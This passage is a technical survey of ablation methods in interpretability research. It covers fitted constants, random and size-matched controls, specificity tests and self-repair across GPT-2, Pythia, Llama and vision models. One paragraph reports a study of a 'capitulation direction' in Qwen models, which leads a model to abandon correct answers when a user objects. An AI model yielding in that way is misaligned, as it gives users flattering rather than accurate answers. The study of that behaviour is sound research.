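If everything downstream is linear and the loss is squared distance, the mean is already optimal under the independence condition described earlier. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, derives a more general approximation for a single neuron. The aim there is to prune networks by replacing neurons with constants, and the experiments use image classifiers, but the algebra applies equally to a language model. To second order, the best constant is

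$$c^* = \frac{\sum_s h_s a_s - \sum_s g_s}{\sum_s h_s},$$

where $a_s$ is the neuron's activation on prompt $s$, and $g_s$ and $h_s$ are the slope and curvature of the loss at that activation. The formula requires the curvatures to add up to more than zero.

When the loss is the difference from the full model's own predictions, every slope is zero, because the real activation gives the minimum loss of zero. The best constant is then the average activation weighted by curvature, so prompts on which the output is more sensitive to the neuron count more. Suppose the activation is 0 on half of the prompts, with a curvature of 3, and 4 on the rest, with a curvature of 1. The plain mean is 2, but the best constant is 1. The approximate gap is 4 at the mean and 3 at the best constant, so a quarter of the mean-ablation gap is excess. If the curvature were the same on every prompt, the mean would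 be the best constant.

This approximation holds only for small changes. Suppose one component alone determines the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", which is $+4$ on 80% of prompts and $-4$ on the other 20%. The curvature is the same in both cases, so the formula gives the plain mean of 2.4. But a logit difference of 2.4 gives "Mary" a probability of 92%, while the full model's average is 79%. The true optimum is about 1.3, which matches the 79% average and has a gap of 0.42, compared with 0.50 for the mean.

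About 15% of the mean-ablation gap in this example is excess, even though there are no later layers to disrupt. The only nonlinear step is converting logits into probabilities, and mean ablation makes the model too confident in "Mary". The excess therefore measures spoofing in general, and disruption in later layers is only one source of it.

### Splitting a measured gap

Suppose a researcher mean-ablates one head and measures a gap of 0.060 on 2,000 held-out IOI prompts. The researcher then fits a constant on a separate set of prompts, starting from the same mean, and measures a gap of 0.021 on the same 2,000 prompts:

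$$0.060 = \underbrace{0.021}_{\text{estimate of lost information}} + \underbrace{0.039}_{\text{excess}}.$$

About 35% of the original effect comes from lost information and 65% from the choice of the mean. The 65% figure is better supported, because the fitted constant removes all of the head's information about the prompt without causing this extra damage. If a longer fit reduced the gap to 0.015, the excess would rise to 0.045.

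The comparison is valid only if both ablations remove the same information. If the mean differs by template but the fitted constant doesn't, mean ablation preserves information about the template, and the "excess" could be negative. The researcher also has to remeasure the mean-ablation effect as a KL divergence, because a fall in logit difference is in different units. Multiplying someone else's result by 33% can't replace fitting a constant, because that figure describes the median component on one task in one model.

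### What a fitted constant can get wrong

The estimate succeeds on some of the toy components from the earlier comparisons and fails on others. Optimal ablation gives the right answer for the component that outputs 0 or 2 and whose output the model never uses. Inserting the mean of 1 activates a harmful later neuron, but any constant below 0.5 or above 1.5 leaves that neuron off, so the optimal gap is zero. If the fit starts at exactly 1, the computed gradient may be zero and the fit would get stuck, but starting at a sample mean of 1.003 would be enough to prevent this.

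The method fails for the component that outputs $-1$ or $+1$ and must match a second component. No constant can match both values, and every constant lowers the correct logit by at least 2 on average. The optimal gap therefore counts a mismatch as lost information. Li and Janson acknowledge that some spoofing can remain in this way. If a component normally sends a strong, exact signal, there may be no value that later layers would treat as "unknown". Fitting constants for both components together would solve the problem in this case, but a researcher would only know to do so if they already suspected that the two had to match.

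Training with dropout would teach a model to treat zero as "this component is missing", as Li and Janson note. Zero ablation would then measure the effect of deleting a component well. But the model would be different from the one trained without dropout, because dropout encourages a model to spread the same work over many components.

The estimate can also be too low. One of the earlier components outputs 1 or 3 to indicate the right name, and a backup takes over if the output falls below 0.5. The optimal constant activates the backup, so the optimal gap is zero even though the intact model relies on the component. Zero is the correct answer to Li and Janson's question, since the model can do just as well without the component, but it is wrong as a measure of what the component normally does. In practice, gradient descent would probably miss the backup because the mean of 2 is a local minimum,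 so the estimate would depend on where the search started.

Li and Janson concede that a fitted constant may activate unused mechanisms, but they think a model is unlikely to have many of these for a complex task, since they would waste capacity. That argument is weaker for IOI, where Wang and colleagues found heads that take over when others are ablated.

Fitting a constant might create the behaviour. One constant for each head and MLP block in GPT-2 small adds up to about 18,000 adjustable numbers, so fitting them all could amount to fine-tuning the model. Li and Janson tested this by fitting constants around random circuits with 400 to 500 connections. These circuits had an average gap of 2.72, lower than the 4.53 with means but still about 15 times the 0.18 of a circuit chosen by their search. They stopped these fits after 200 batches instead of the usual 10,000, though a smaller check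 suggested that more training would help the random circuits little.

This is good evidence that constants alone can't produce IOI from arbitrary parts of the model. It is weaker evidence about ablating a single head, because nearly all of the model remains and there are many more ways to compensate.

### The choice of loss and task data

Li and Janson compare the ablated model's predictions with the full model's, not with the correct answers. Suppose a model works out a good answer and then adds noise that changes its predictions without making them better or worse on average. Removing the noise would not change a score based on correct answers, but it would produce a gap under Li and Janson's measure. If the score were based on correct answers, a model ablated with a fitted constant could outperform the full model, which would make the measured loss of information negative.

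The choice of prompts affects the gap because the constant, like the balanced IOI average, can keep anything the prompts share. A head that signals only that some name has appeared twice could therefore have an optimal gap of zero on IOI, where every prompt repeats a name, and a large one on general text. The gap measures only the information that distinguishes one task prompt from another, so it can leave out part of what the component contributes to the task.

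An average gap can also hide what happens on rare prompts. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* fitted constants around Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit and checked whether it chose the same name as GPT-2 small. The full model chose the wrong name on only 884 of 100,000 prompts. The circuit's agreement with the full model was:

| Replacement outside the circuit | Prompts the model gets right | Prompts the model gets wrong |
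|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Resampled | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Optimal | 100.0% | 10.0% |

With fitted constants, the circuit nearly always gave the right name, including on 90% of the prompts where the full model gave the wrong one. The constants were fitted to the full model's predictions, including its errors, but errors made up only about 1% of the data and so had little influence on the fit. The causes of these errors were mostly outside the circuit, and the average gap can be low even if they are removed. For circuits that complete Python docstrings, fitted constants reproduced more of the model's errors in some circuits and fewer in others.

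### Use in the MIB benchmark

In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested whether fitted constants help find circuits. They fitted a constant for each component, using cross-entropy loss on the task data rather than the difference from the full model's predictions. They then estimated each connection's importance by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient of the score, which takes much less compute than running every ablation.

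To evaluate the resulting circuits, they replaced everything outside with activations from paired prompts and measured faithfulness at a range of circuit sizes. The scores below are the average distance from perfect faithfulness, so lower is better:

| Task and model | Circuits found with means | With optimal constants | With paired activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
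| IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Paired activations did best, which Mueller and colleagues expected because the evaluation also used them. Optimal constants clearly beat means only on multiple choice. On a second score, which is higher for circuits that do the task well, optimal constants got 0.95 on IOI in GPT-2 small, against 0.29 for means, but the two were level in the other two cases. In a small model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, they were again nearly equal at identifying the right connections.

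These results suggest that switching to fitted constants will not alone produce better circuits, but they barely test how much of the effect comes from lost information and how much from spoofing. The importance estimates assume that the score changes linearly with the activation, so they miss much of the nonlinear response through which replacing an activation with its mean causes extra damage. Mueller and colleagues also excluded any method that took more than a week to run, which ruled out optimal ablation on the larger models.

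Other researchers have been slow to adopt the method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* describes it but uses zero and mean ablation instead, and Park and colleagues leave it for future work.

Some recent work sets nearly the opposite standard to optimal ablation, which looks for the least damaging replacement. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) divides a model's weight matrices into pieces, and counts a piece as unimportant on an input only if the output stays the same however much of it is ablated. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) trains such a decomposition partly against the most damaging combination of partial ablations that gradient ascent can find. The two standards give different results for the toy component that the model never uses. Its optimal gap is zero, but scaling its output down from 2 to 1 lowers the correct logit by 2.

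## Controls that separate a specific effect from general damage

Fitting a constant can show how much of the damage came from the choice of average, but not whether the rest is related to the task. Ablating almost any part of a network does some harm, so a researcher who suspects that a head performs a task also needs to know how far the score falls when other heads are ablated the same way, and whether ablating this head harms other tasks.

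In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) applied a series of such controls in GPT-2 small, and each one affected which claims the results could support. The study used only zero ablation, and Huang lists mean ablation among the checks not done. The same controls apply to mean ablation, but the numbers may differ.

### Checking what the code ablates

Each attention head in GPT-2 small computes 64 numbers at each token position. The attention layer joins the outputs of its 12 heads and multiplies them by one large matrix, the output projection. If $z_h$ is the output of head $h$ and $W_h$ is that head's part of the matrix, the layer adds

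$$y = \sum_{h=1}^{12} z_h W_h$$

to the residual stream, plus a constant. Any of the 768 numbers in $y$ can contain contributions from all 12 heads.

To ablate the first head, the code has to replace $z_1$ before this multiplication. Overwriting the first 64 numbers of $y$ with a hook (a function that alters a layer's output while the model runs) on the whole attention layer is easier, but it removes a twelfth of the channels from every head's contribution and leaves most of the first head's in place.

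Huang found this mistake in existing code and measured its consequences by ablating all 144 heads both ways on a copying task. The two sets of effects were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.057$), and the two methods shared none of their five most important heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001 and the top fives again did not overlap.

The mistake is just as easy to make with means. A popular sanity check reinserts the existing activation and confirms that nothing changes. This doesn't catch the mistake, because writing the wrong 64 numbers back unchanged also has no effect. A better test compares the layer's output $y$ with and without the ablation. If $\bar z_h$ is the head's mean output, $y$ should change by exactly $(\bar z_h - z_h)W_h$. Huang's code includes similar tests, which confirm that the hook changes only the requested head's numbers and that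 removing the hook restores the original output.

### Choosing a score with room to move

In Huang's copying task, the model sees a prompt such as "A B C D. A B C", with common English words in place of the letters, and should predict the fourth word. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of these right, but 0.0% of the simple additions used as the comparison task.

Accuracy is a poor measure in both cases. It can't fall below zero on the additions, and on the copying task an ablation can do considerable damage without changing which word the model ranks first. The average log-probability of the right word was $-0.83$ nats (units of natural logarithm), or a probability of about 44%. An ablation could halve that probability and still leave the right word ranked first. Huang therefore used log-probability to select and test heads.

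A graded score also has a weakness, because log-probability changes even when a model only becomes more or less confident. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, found that effects on accuracy and on log-probability were practically unrelated across the blocks of an image classifier. They also measured the rank of the right answer among all the answers, which doesn't change when all the scores are multiplied by the same positive number. The rank of the right token would serve the same purpose in a language model.

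### Comparing with random components

Huang chose the five heads that mattered most on half of the copying prompts and measured them on the other half. The comparison was with 1,000 random sets of five heads, and with 1,000 sets that had the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set but excluded the selected heads. The table gives the average loss of log-probability in nats, with the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the control sets in brackets:

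| Heads | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Random | 0.029 ($-0.033$ to 0.113) | 0.080 ($-0.026$ to 0.231) |
| Random, same layers | 0.051 (0.001 to 0.098) | 0.054 ($-0.017$ to 0.128) |

No control set of either kind in GPT-2 small matched the selected heads, so the selected heads matter more than typical heads for this task. However, Huang averaged the results of single-head ablations rather than ablating five heads together. The 1,000 draws therefore required no extra compute, but the comparison does not measure damage that arises only when several heads are ablated at once.

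If the selected units are mean-ablated, the random control sets have to be mean-ablated too. In the grammar experiment by Kryvosheieva and colleagues, mean ablation lowered performance by 5.82 points for random units and 7.88 points for selected units. Zero-ablating the random units instead would have made the effect of the selected units look much more specific than it was.

The number of random sets limits how strong the evidence from a comparison can be. If none of $B$ random sets does as much damage as the selected set, the usual estimate of the p-value is $1/(B+1)$, which is 0.048 for 20 sets and 0.5 for one. A single random set can also mislead. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested sets of 100 heads in a vision-language model by forcing them to attend to a chosen part of an image. Random sets from the same layers scored from $-0.34$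 to $+0.84$, a range that included the scores of every set chosen for attending to the relevant region. Earlier studies of such heads had compared the selected heads with one random set.

In *Borrowed Geometry*, Bektursun (2026) placed a layer of a frozen Gemma model inside an agent that controls a simulated robot, then compared one chosen head with just one control head from the same layer. Zeroing the chosen head lowered the success rate from 63.3% to 10.0%, while zeroing the control head lowered it to 46.7%. The first drop was 3.2 times as large as the second, but the ratio averaged only 1.8 over five training runs. When Bektursun ablated all 32 heads in the layer one by one, the chosen head ranked fourth for damage.

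The type of component matters as well, because an MLP block usually does more than a single head. Li and Subramani, in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, matched their random controls to each circuit in both size and type. They measured necessity as

$$\frac{\text{accuracy with control ablated} - \text{accuracy with circuit ablated}}{\text{accuracy of the full model}},$$

so damage that any similar set would cause cancels out.

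Matching controls by component type can be impossible when a circuit includes most of the components of that type. In Gemma 2 2B, one circuit for addition consists of about 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. That leaves about two for a control set that should contain 24, so some of the circuit's measured necessity may reflect how much MLP blocks matter in general.

A control should also come from the same model. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, looked for a direction in the residual stream that makes a model abandon a correct answer when the user objects. They removed it by projection rather than mean ablation, subtracting its component from the stream at every layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered the rate at which correct answers turned into wrong ones by 4.8 percentage points (95% interval 1.2 to 8.3).

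As a negative control, they removed a direction that had failed their validation test and found a fall of 2.1 points, with an interval from a 5.9-point fall to a 2.1-point rise. They conclude that the intervention doesn't disturb the model in some generic way. That seems too strong, because the control direction came from the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B and its interval includes the 4.8-point fall found in the 7B model. A rough calculation puts the difference between the two effects at 2.7 points, give or take 5.3. A better control would have been random directions in the 7B model, each removing about as much of the stream as the original direction.

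### Matching the size of the change

Randomly chosen components can be too weak a control. Mean ablation changes a component's output by its deviation from the mean, so ablating a head whose output barely varies has little effect. In the second-order expansion, the curvature term grows with the square of this change. If later layers respond with equal curvature to two heads, and one varies three times as much as the other, ablating it causes nine times as much damage through this term, even if neither head carries any information about the task.

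One remedy is to choose control sets that change the activations by about as much as the target set does. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) does this for features found by a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks activations into many simpler parts. It adds random features to the control set until their combined contribution to the residual stream is about as long a vector as that of the target features. The same method works for heads if the sets are matched on the length of the combined change that mean ablation makes.

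Besides the difference in size, later components may not read what a random component writes. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026), a study of Pythia models early in training, therefore matched on more properties. At that stage, the models give the wrong, repeated name a higher logit than the correct one on IOI prompts. Dahiya and Blondin selected heads that seemed to promote the repeated name and replaced the heads' outputs at the final token with averages over prompts in which no name repeats. The logit difference improved.

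An improvement can also come from general damage, because when a model is wrong on average, almost anything that erases its preference will look like a repair. The official 160M-parameter model had an average logit difference of $-0.753$ at this stage. Replacing the residual stream at the second mention of the repeated name with random vectors of the same length raised it to $+0.167$, almost as much as inserting real activations from another prompt did.

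Dahiya and Blondin compared the selected heads with 200 control sets from the same layers, matching each head on six properties, including the length of its output, its attention to each mention of a name, and how strongly it directly promoted the repeated name. In the official model, the selected heads improved the logit difference by 1.092, and no control set improved it by more than 0.056. In a separately trained model of the same size, the selected heads improved it by 0.319 and the best control set by 0.316. On a stricter score that also included an unrelated third name, at least one control set did better than the selected heads. The specific heads clearly mattered in the first model, but the evidence in the second is much weaker.

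It is also possible to keep the component and randomise the change itself. Kousar and Zia did this in MambaVision, a vision model that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, a recurrent alternative to attention. Mean ablation adds the change $\Delta = \bar{x} - x$ to a block's output $x$. Their control, a size-matched null, adds the same numbers shuffled among the channels:

$$\Delta_{\text{null}} = \Pi\Delta, \qquad |\Pi\Delta| = |\Delta|,$$

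where $\Pi$ is a random reordering that stays the same for all images. The null enters the network at the same place and has the same length, but it no longer points in the direction of what the block computed.

Across 50,000 images, the most damaging single ablation lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, while its shuffled versions lowered it by 1.29 on average. Averaged over the smallest model's 12 blocks, the effects of real and shuffled changes on accuracy differed by less than 0.05 points. The location of the change mattered far more than its direction. Changes of about the same relative size lowered accuracy by 0.58 points in one block and 0.08 in another.

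The blocks may still compute something, despite these results. Ablating all six attention blocks together lowered performance by 20.6 points, while a shuffled control that preserved how the changes lined up between blocks lowered it by 7.8. Single ablations in this model lowered it by only 0.34 points on average, which left little room for a difference between the real and shuffled changes. In DeiT-Small, a vision model that uses only attention, the real and shuffled changes often did very different amounts of damage.

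In DeiT-Small's first layer, the shuffling null caused a drop of 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation. Shuffling can put a large number into a channel that normally holds small ones, which creates a new kind of unusual activation. Kousar and Zia therefore also used a null that flips the signs of about half of the channels but keeps each number's size in its original channel. This null is weaker because it leaves the other half of the change unchanged, but it gave similar results in MambaVision.

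Matching on size matters for comparisons between replacement values too. If the inserted activation comes from an unrelated prompt $X'$, the change has an average squared length of

$$\mathbb{E}|a(X') - a(X)|^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}|d(X)|^2,$$

twice that of mean ablation, so it is typically about 1.4 times as long. Resampling can therefore do more damage than the mean simply because it moves the network further. Less damage from resampling is harder to explain away, since it happens in spite of the larger change.

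Size matching can also be too strict. A head that passes on different names has to vary to do so, and the other heads that vary as much may be important too. The selected head may therefore carry the information in question even if ablating it does no more damage than ablating them.

### Testing on prompts that played no part in the selection

The heads with the largest measured effects rank highest partly by chance. Suppose none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads mattered, and each measured effect were pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats. The top five would still show an average effect of about 0.11 nats, while random sets drawn from the same measurements would average zero. Comparing them on the prompts used to select the top five would therefore show a convincing difference even though no head had an effect.

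An advantage that comes from luck disappears on new prompts. Huang's ranking was stable, with a rank correlation of 0.974 between the two halves of the data, which rules out noise in the choice of prompts as an explanation for the 0.412 nats. But general damage is just as repeatable as a specific effect, so a stable ranking isn't evidence of function.

Mean ablation needs another set of prompts to compute the average. Dahiya and Blondin used separate prompts for finding candidate heads, ranking them, computing the averages and measuring the effect. The prompts for averaging and measuring shared no names or sentence templates, which guards against an average that happens to suit the test sentences.

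Prompts from one template aren't independent evidence. In the separately trained Pythia model, the main experiment on the selected heads gave an improvement of 0.180. Resampling only the prompts gave a 95% interval of 0.110 to 0.248, while resampling the templates as well widened it to 0.004 to 0.362. With only three or four templates, adding hundreds more prompts would do little to narrow this wider interval.

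### Testing other tasks

A component can pass all of these controls and still have no special connection with the task. Mechanistic Validity calls this the bottleneck confound. Many computations depend on the component because they pass through it, but it implements none of them in particular. Suppose an early MLP block converts every token into a form that the later layers can read. Ablating it would ruin performance on IOI, arithmetic and grammar, and would do much more damage to each than ablating a random component, even though the block doesn't choose a name, add numbers or match a verb to its subject.

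*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which removing a small group of "keystone neurons" makes a model fail all four benchmarks tested. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ablating random neurons had a comparable effect only when close to 10% of all neurons were removed. A researcher who tested only one benchmark could easily have mistaken the keystone neurons for the circuit responsible for that task.

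Huang tested specificity by subtracting the loss on the additions from the loss on the copying task. In GPT-2 small, the difference was 0.139 nats for the selected heads and averaged 0.011 for random sets, but 7.8% of random sets had a difference at least as large as the selected heads' ($p = 0.078$). In a single larger run with 500 examples per task, which Huang had committed to in advance, the difference shrank to 0.056 ($p = 0.274$). Ablating the selected heads still damaged copying far more than ablating the controls did, but little evidence remained that the heads served copying in particular. In DistilGPT2, the difference was 0.492 and no random set matched it ($p = 0.001$).

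The original figures imply that ablating the heads did about 0.27 nats of damage on the additions and about 1.5 times as much on copying. Mechanistic Validity computes a specificity ratio from losses relative to the intact score, requires it to exceed 1.0, and counts 1.5 to 3.0 as moderate. Such a threshold needs a random baseline because, as Huang's result shows, ablating randomly chosen sets of heads will often damage one task more than another.

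The additions were also a questionable comparison because GPT-2 small couldn't do them. Ablating the heads can't have damaged an ability that the model didn't have, and the lower log-probability may reflect the loss of something more basic, such as predicting that a number comes next. Mechanistic Validity recommends comparing with a related task, such as subject–verb agreement for IOI. Ideally, the model should also do both tasks about equally well. If general damage lowers the logit of every right answer by 1, accuracy will collapse on a task where the right answer normally leads by 0.5 logits and stay the same on one where it leads by 5. The damage would then look specific to the harder task.

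Li and Subramani avoided this problem by keeping the task fixed and changing the circuit. The specificity gap is the difference between the accuracy a task lost when they ablated its own circuit and the average it lost when they ablated the other tasks' circuits. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice task about object colours, and easy and hard science questions.

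To find the circuits, they used two methods that estimate each component's importance from gradients, EAP-IG and RelP. A component entered a task's circuit if it was in the top 10% on at least half of 1,000 examples. They then measured accuracy on 200 other examples. The specificity gaps in their main experiments with zeros and in the repeat with means, in percentage points, were:

| Circuit made of | Search method | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
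|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Switching from zero to mean ablation hardly changed the results for heads and MLP blocks. Losses under the two methods correlated at 0.97, and average necessity for the EAP-IG circuits was 0.56 with zero ablation and 0.59 with mean ablation. Ablating these circuits did far more damage than ablating random sets of components, but ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. With only the random control, the circuits for every task except Boolean logic would have appeared successful.

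The circuits for different tasks were similar to begin with. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56% of their combined components on average, while the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task shared only 23%. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads attended mostly to the start-of-text marker, which carries no information about the question.

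Even ablating components that appeared in only one of two tasks' circuits usually harmed other tasks about as much as the task whose circuit contained them. The exception was addition, where ablating the components found only in its circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

Circuits built from neurons were much more specific but less consistent across examples. The neurons that recurred made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. Ablating them did not change accuracy on IOI, but every model started at 100% on that task, so smaller effects could have gone unnoticed.

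A component with a low specificity gap may still be more than infrastructure. A head that copies words from earlier in the prompt might do essential work in several tasks, and Li and Subramani suggest that such reuse may help models generalise. But when the gap is low, the ablation is not evidence that the component belongs to one particular task.

Ablating some components harms one capability much more than general performance. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, ablating five heads in Llama-3.1-8B reduced its performance on school maths problems by more than a third, but on general tasks by only 1.0%, with either zero or mean ablation. It also greatly reduced performance on plain arithmetic, so these heads seem to matter for maths more broadly. A double dissociation would be stronger evidence still: ablating one set of heads would harm maths but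 not grammar, and ablating another would do the reverse. If one task were simply more fragile, both ablations should harm it.

Researchers can check a test of specificity by running it on components that should fail it. Kadir and Sonntag blocked attention to the image in groups of heads chosen to cause general damage, including whole layers and random sets of 400 heads. Their score for visual necessity stayed at or below 0.025 for these groups, compared with about 0.125 for their best selected heads. The score subtracted the damage done when the image didn't show the right answer, but that damage was always close to zero, so the subtraction barely changed the score. A second version used a question that the model could answer from the text alone, and the heads chosen to cause general damage again scored far lower than the best selected heads.

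All of these controls can still miss a disturbance that is specific to the task. Suppose the unused toy component that outputs 0 or 2 feeds a neuron that can affect only the choice between names in IOI. Inserting the component's mean lowers the right name's logit by 2 on both selection prompts and new prompts, far more than ablating a typical random component would, and leaves other tasks untouched. Shuffling the change among the channels would probably miss the neuron and do no harm, so the component's content would wrongly appear to matter even against a size-matched null, though resampling would still expose the mistake.

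## Following the disturbance through later layers

The controls so far all measure damage at the model's output. A researcher can also trace how the damage got there by checking what changes in later layers when the mean replaces the original activation. The original hypothesis gains support if the damage passes through a head that was thought to use the ablated information, but not if it passes through a rescaling step or through neurons that are inactive on every ordinary prompt.

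### The part that comes from rescaling

The simplest case is a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M. Attention heads and the MLP block run in parallel within each layer of this model, so no other head or neuron receives this head's output. Even so, when the head is ablated, the change in the right token's logit usually differs from the change in the head's direct effect, because the model divides the final residual stream by a scale $S$, proportional to the stream's length, before computing the logits.

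If the ablation changes the scale from $S$ to $S'$ and the head's direct effect by $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE},$$

as Rushing and Nanda showed in 2024. The first term is the surprising one. When the stream gets shorter, the model divides by a smaller number, which amplifies whatever the other components wrote.

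Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is $0.02 \times 15 = 0.30$ and the second is $1.02 \times (-0.5) = -0.51$, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Self-repair, which Rushing and Nanda define as $\Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}$, is 0.29. Rescaling alone therefore offsets more than half of the expected loss, without any other component compensating for the ablated head.

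Rushing and Nanda measured how often this happens by ablating one last-layer head in Pythia-160M on a million tokens of its training text and keeping the 2% of tokens on which the head had the largest direct effect. The ratio $S/S'$ was above 1 on 98.75% of these tokens under mean ablation, 90.66% under resampling and 100% under zero ablation. Mean ablation nearly always shortened the stream, as the norm identity would suggest for a head whose output doesn't tend to cancel the others'. These percentages needn't hold for a typical head or token, because Rushing and Nanda picked this head for showing the effect well, and when a head strongly promotes the right token, its output probably points in the same direction as much of the stream.

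A ratio below 1 has the opposite effect. With $S/S' = 0.98$ in the same example, the logit falls by $0.30 + 0.49 = 0.79$, which is more than the head contributed. This is downstream breakage under Rushing and Nanda's definition, since the direct effect was positive and the self-repair is negative, even though no head or neuron has malfunctioned. Finding breakage is therefore a reason to look further, and rescaling is the first explanation to rule out.

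The size of this term depends on the score. Rescaling multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so it can't change which token ranks first. It changes a logit difference only in proportion to that difference. At a ratio of 1.02, a single logit of 15 would rise by 0.30, while GPT-2 small's average logit difference of 3.56 on IOI would rise by 0.07.

Estimates of how much rescaling matters differ widely. Rushing and Nanda found that it made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they had to cap the figure for each token between 0 and 100% to get a usable average, and they advise against treating it as precise. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that renormalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they audited in instruction-tuned models. The second study disturbed one or two neurons and measured how particular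 later neurons and directions responded, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. It is easy enough to measure the ratio for the component being studied.

For mean ablation, this calculation also has to include the direct effect of the mean activation. An activation from an unrelated prompt has a direct effect near zero on average, but the mean activation's direct effect may not be near zero. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct logit and its mean would contribute 0.1, then $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is $-0.4$. Using $-0.5$ instead would overstate self-repair by 0.1.

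### Freezing parts of the network

To separate rescaling from everything else, the researcher can record the scale during the normal run and reuse it during the ablated one. With $S' = S$, the formula reduces to $\Delta\text{logit} = \Delta\mathrm{DE}$. The same trick works for later heads and MLP blocks, whose outputs can also stay fixed at their normal values. Releasing them in stages shows where the damage arises. For the head in the example, now in a middle layer, the results might be:

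| What can react to the ablation | Change in the right logit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $-0.50$ |
| The final rescaling only | $-0.21$ |
| The final rescaling and all later components | $-0.90$ |

Letting the later heads and MLP blocks react lowers the logit by a further 0.69, including any effect they have on the final scale. An ordinary ablation would measure only the total drop of 0.90. A researcher who subtracted the direct effect from this total would find 0.40 of breakage and might miss that rescaling had hidden a larger loss.

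Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing the normalisation to keep an ablated model closer to its usual state. This removes one side effect, but freezing the scale inside the network also passes later layers a stream that hasn't been rescaled to its usual length, which may disturb them in a new way. It seems safer to use the frozen run as a diagnostic alongside the ordinary one.

Another option is to use a model with no rescaling. Baroni and Schaeffer (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed this step from every GPT-2 model, which raised the validation loss of the largest by only 0.03. Direct effects in these models are exact. But attribution patching, which estimates the effect of replacing an activation by assuming that the score changes linearly with it, did not become significantly more accurate. It should have if rescaling were the main source of nonlinearity,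 so most of the nonlinear response to an ablation probably comes from attention patterns and MLP neurons, which have to be examined separately.

Inserting the mean into one connection at a time can show which later components account for the further 0.69 loss. If most of the loss comes through an MLP block with no known role in the task, and not through the later head that supposedly uses the information, the score fell for some reason other than the missing information.

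The losses from changing one connection at a time may not add up to the loss from changing them all. If a neuron compares the outputs of two later heads that both read the ablated one, changing what only one of them receives creates a mismatch, while changing both may not. Locating the damage also doesn't explain it, because the later head may have lost information it needs or received something misleading. To tell these apart, the researcher can try several values on the same connection, including a real activation from another prompt and a fitted constant.

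### Components that push back

Later components can also change their outputs in ways that reduce the damage. Rushing and Nanda give a simple example of this happening without any backup. A head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3. They found such neurons in several models. They examined the tokens where one late head in Llama-7B had its largest direct effect. On over 40% of those tokens, the single neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of that effect. In Pythia-160M, the neurons responsible varied from prompt to prompt, and no single neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

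Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, give an exact way to account for all this. They zero-ablated the heads that retrieve the right name in IOI, and wrote the resulting fall in the logit difference as

$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

$D$ is the direct contribution that the ablated heads lost. $R$ comes from copy-suppression heads, which normally lower the logit of a name the model is about to predict but lower it less once the signal for that name weakens. $B$ is the net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and MLP blocks, and $N$ is the effect of the final rescaling. All four can be negative.

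In GPT-2 XL, ablating the ten most important retrieval heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair. Other heads and MLP blocks supplied 0.51, weaker copy suppression 0.32, and rescaling the remaining 0.14. The amount of repair varies greatly between models. For a direct loss of 0.5 logits, Pythia-410M restored about 0.55, so the ablated model was slightly better at the task than the intact one. Pythia-12B restored only about 0.12. Ablation could therefore make the same kind of head look useless in one model and important in another.

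The equation also holds for mean ablation, as long as $D$ is the measured change in the heads' direct contributions. A large negative $B$ would indicate breakage. A small $B$ is less informative because $B$ is a sum over components, and positive terms can cancel negative ones, so the individual terms are worth inspecting.

Researchers disagree about whether unusual activations trigger these responses. Rushing and Nanda suspected that many cases of self-repair are side effects of pushing the model into states that no input produces, and concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely. Ahmad and colleagues argue for a single mechanism in which later components always oppose the signal in proportion to its strength, so ablating the source reduces their opposition.

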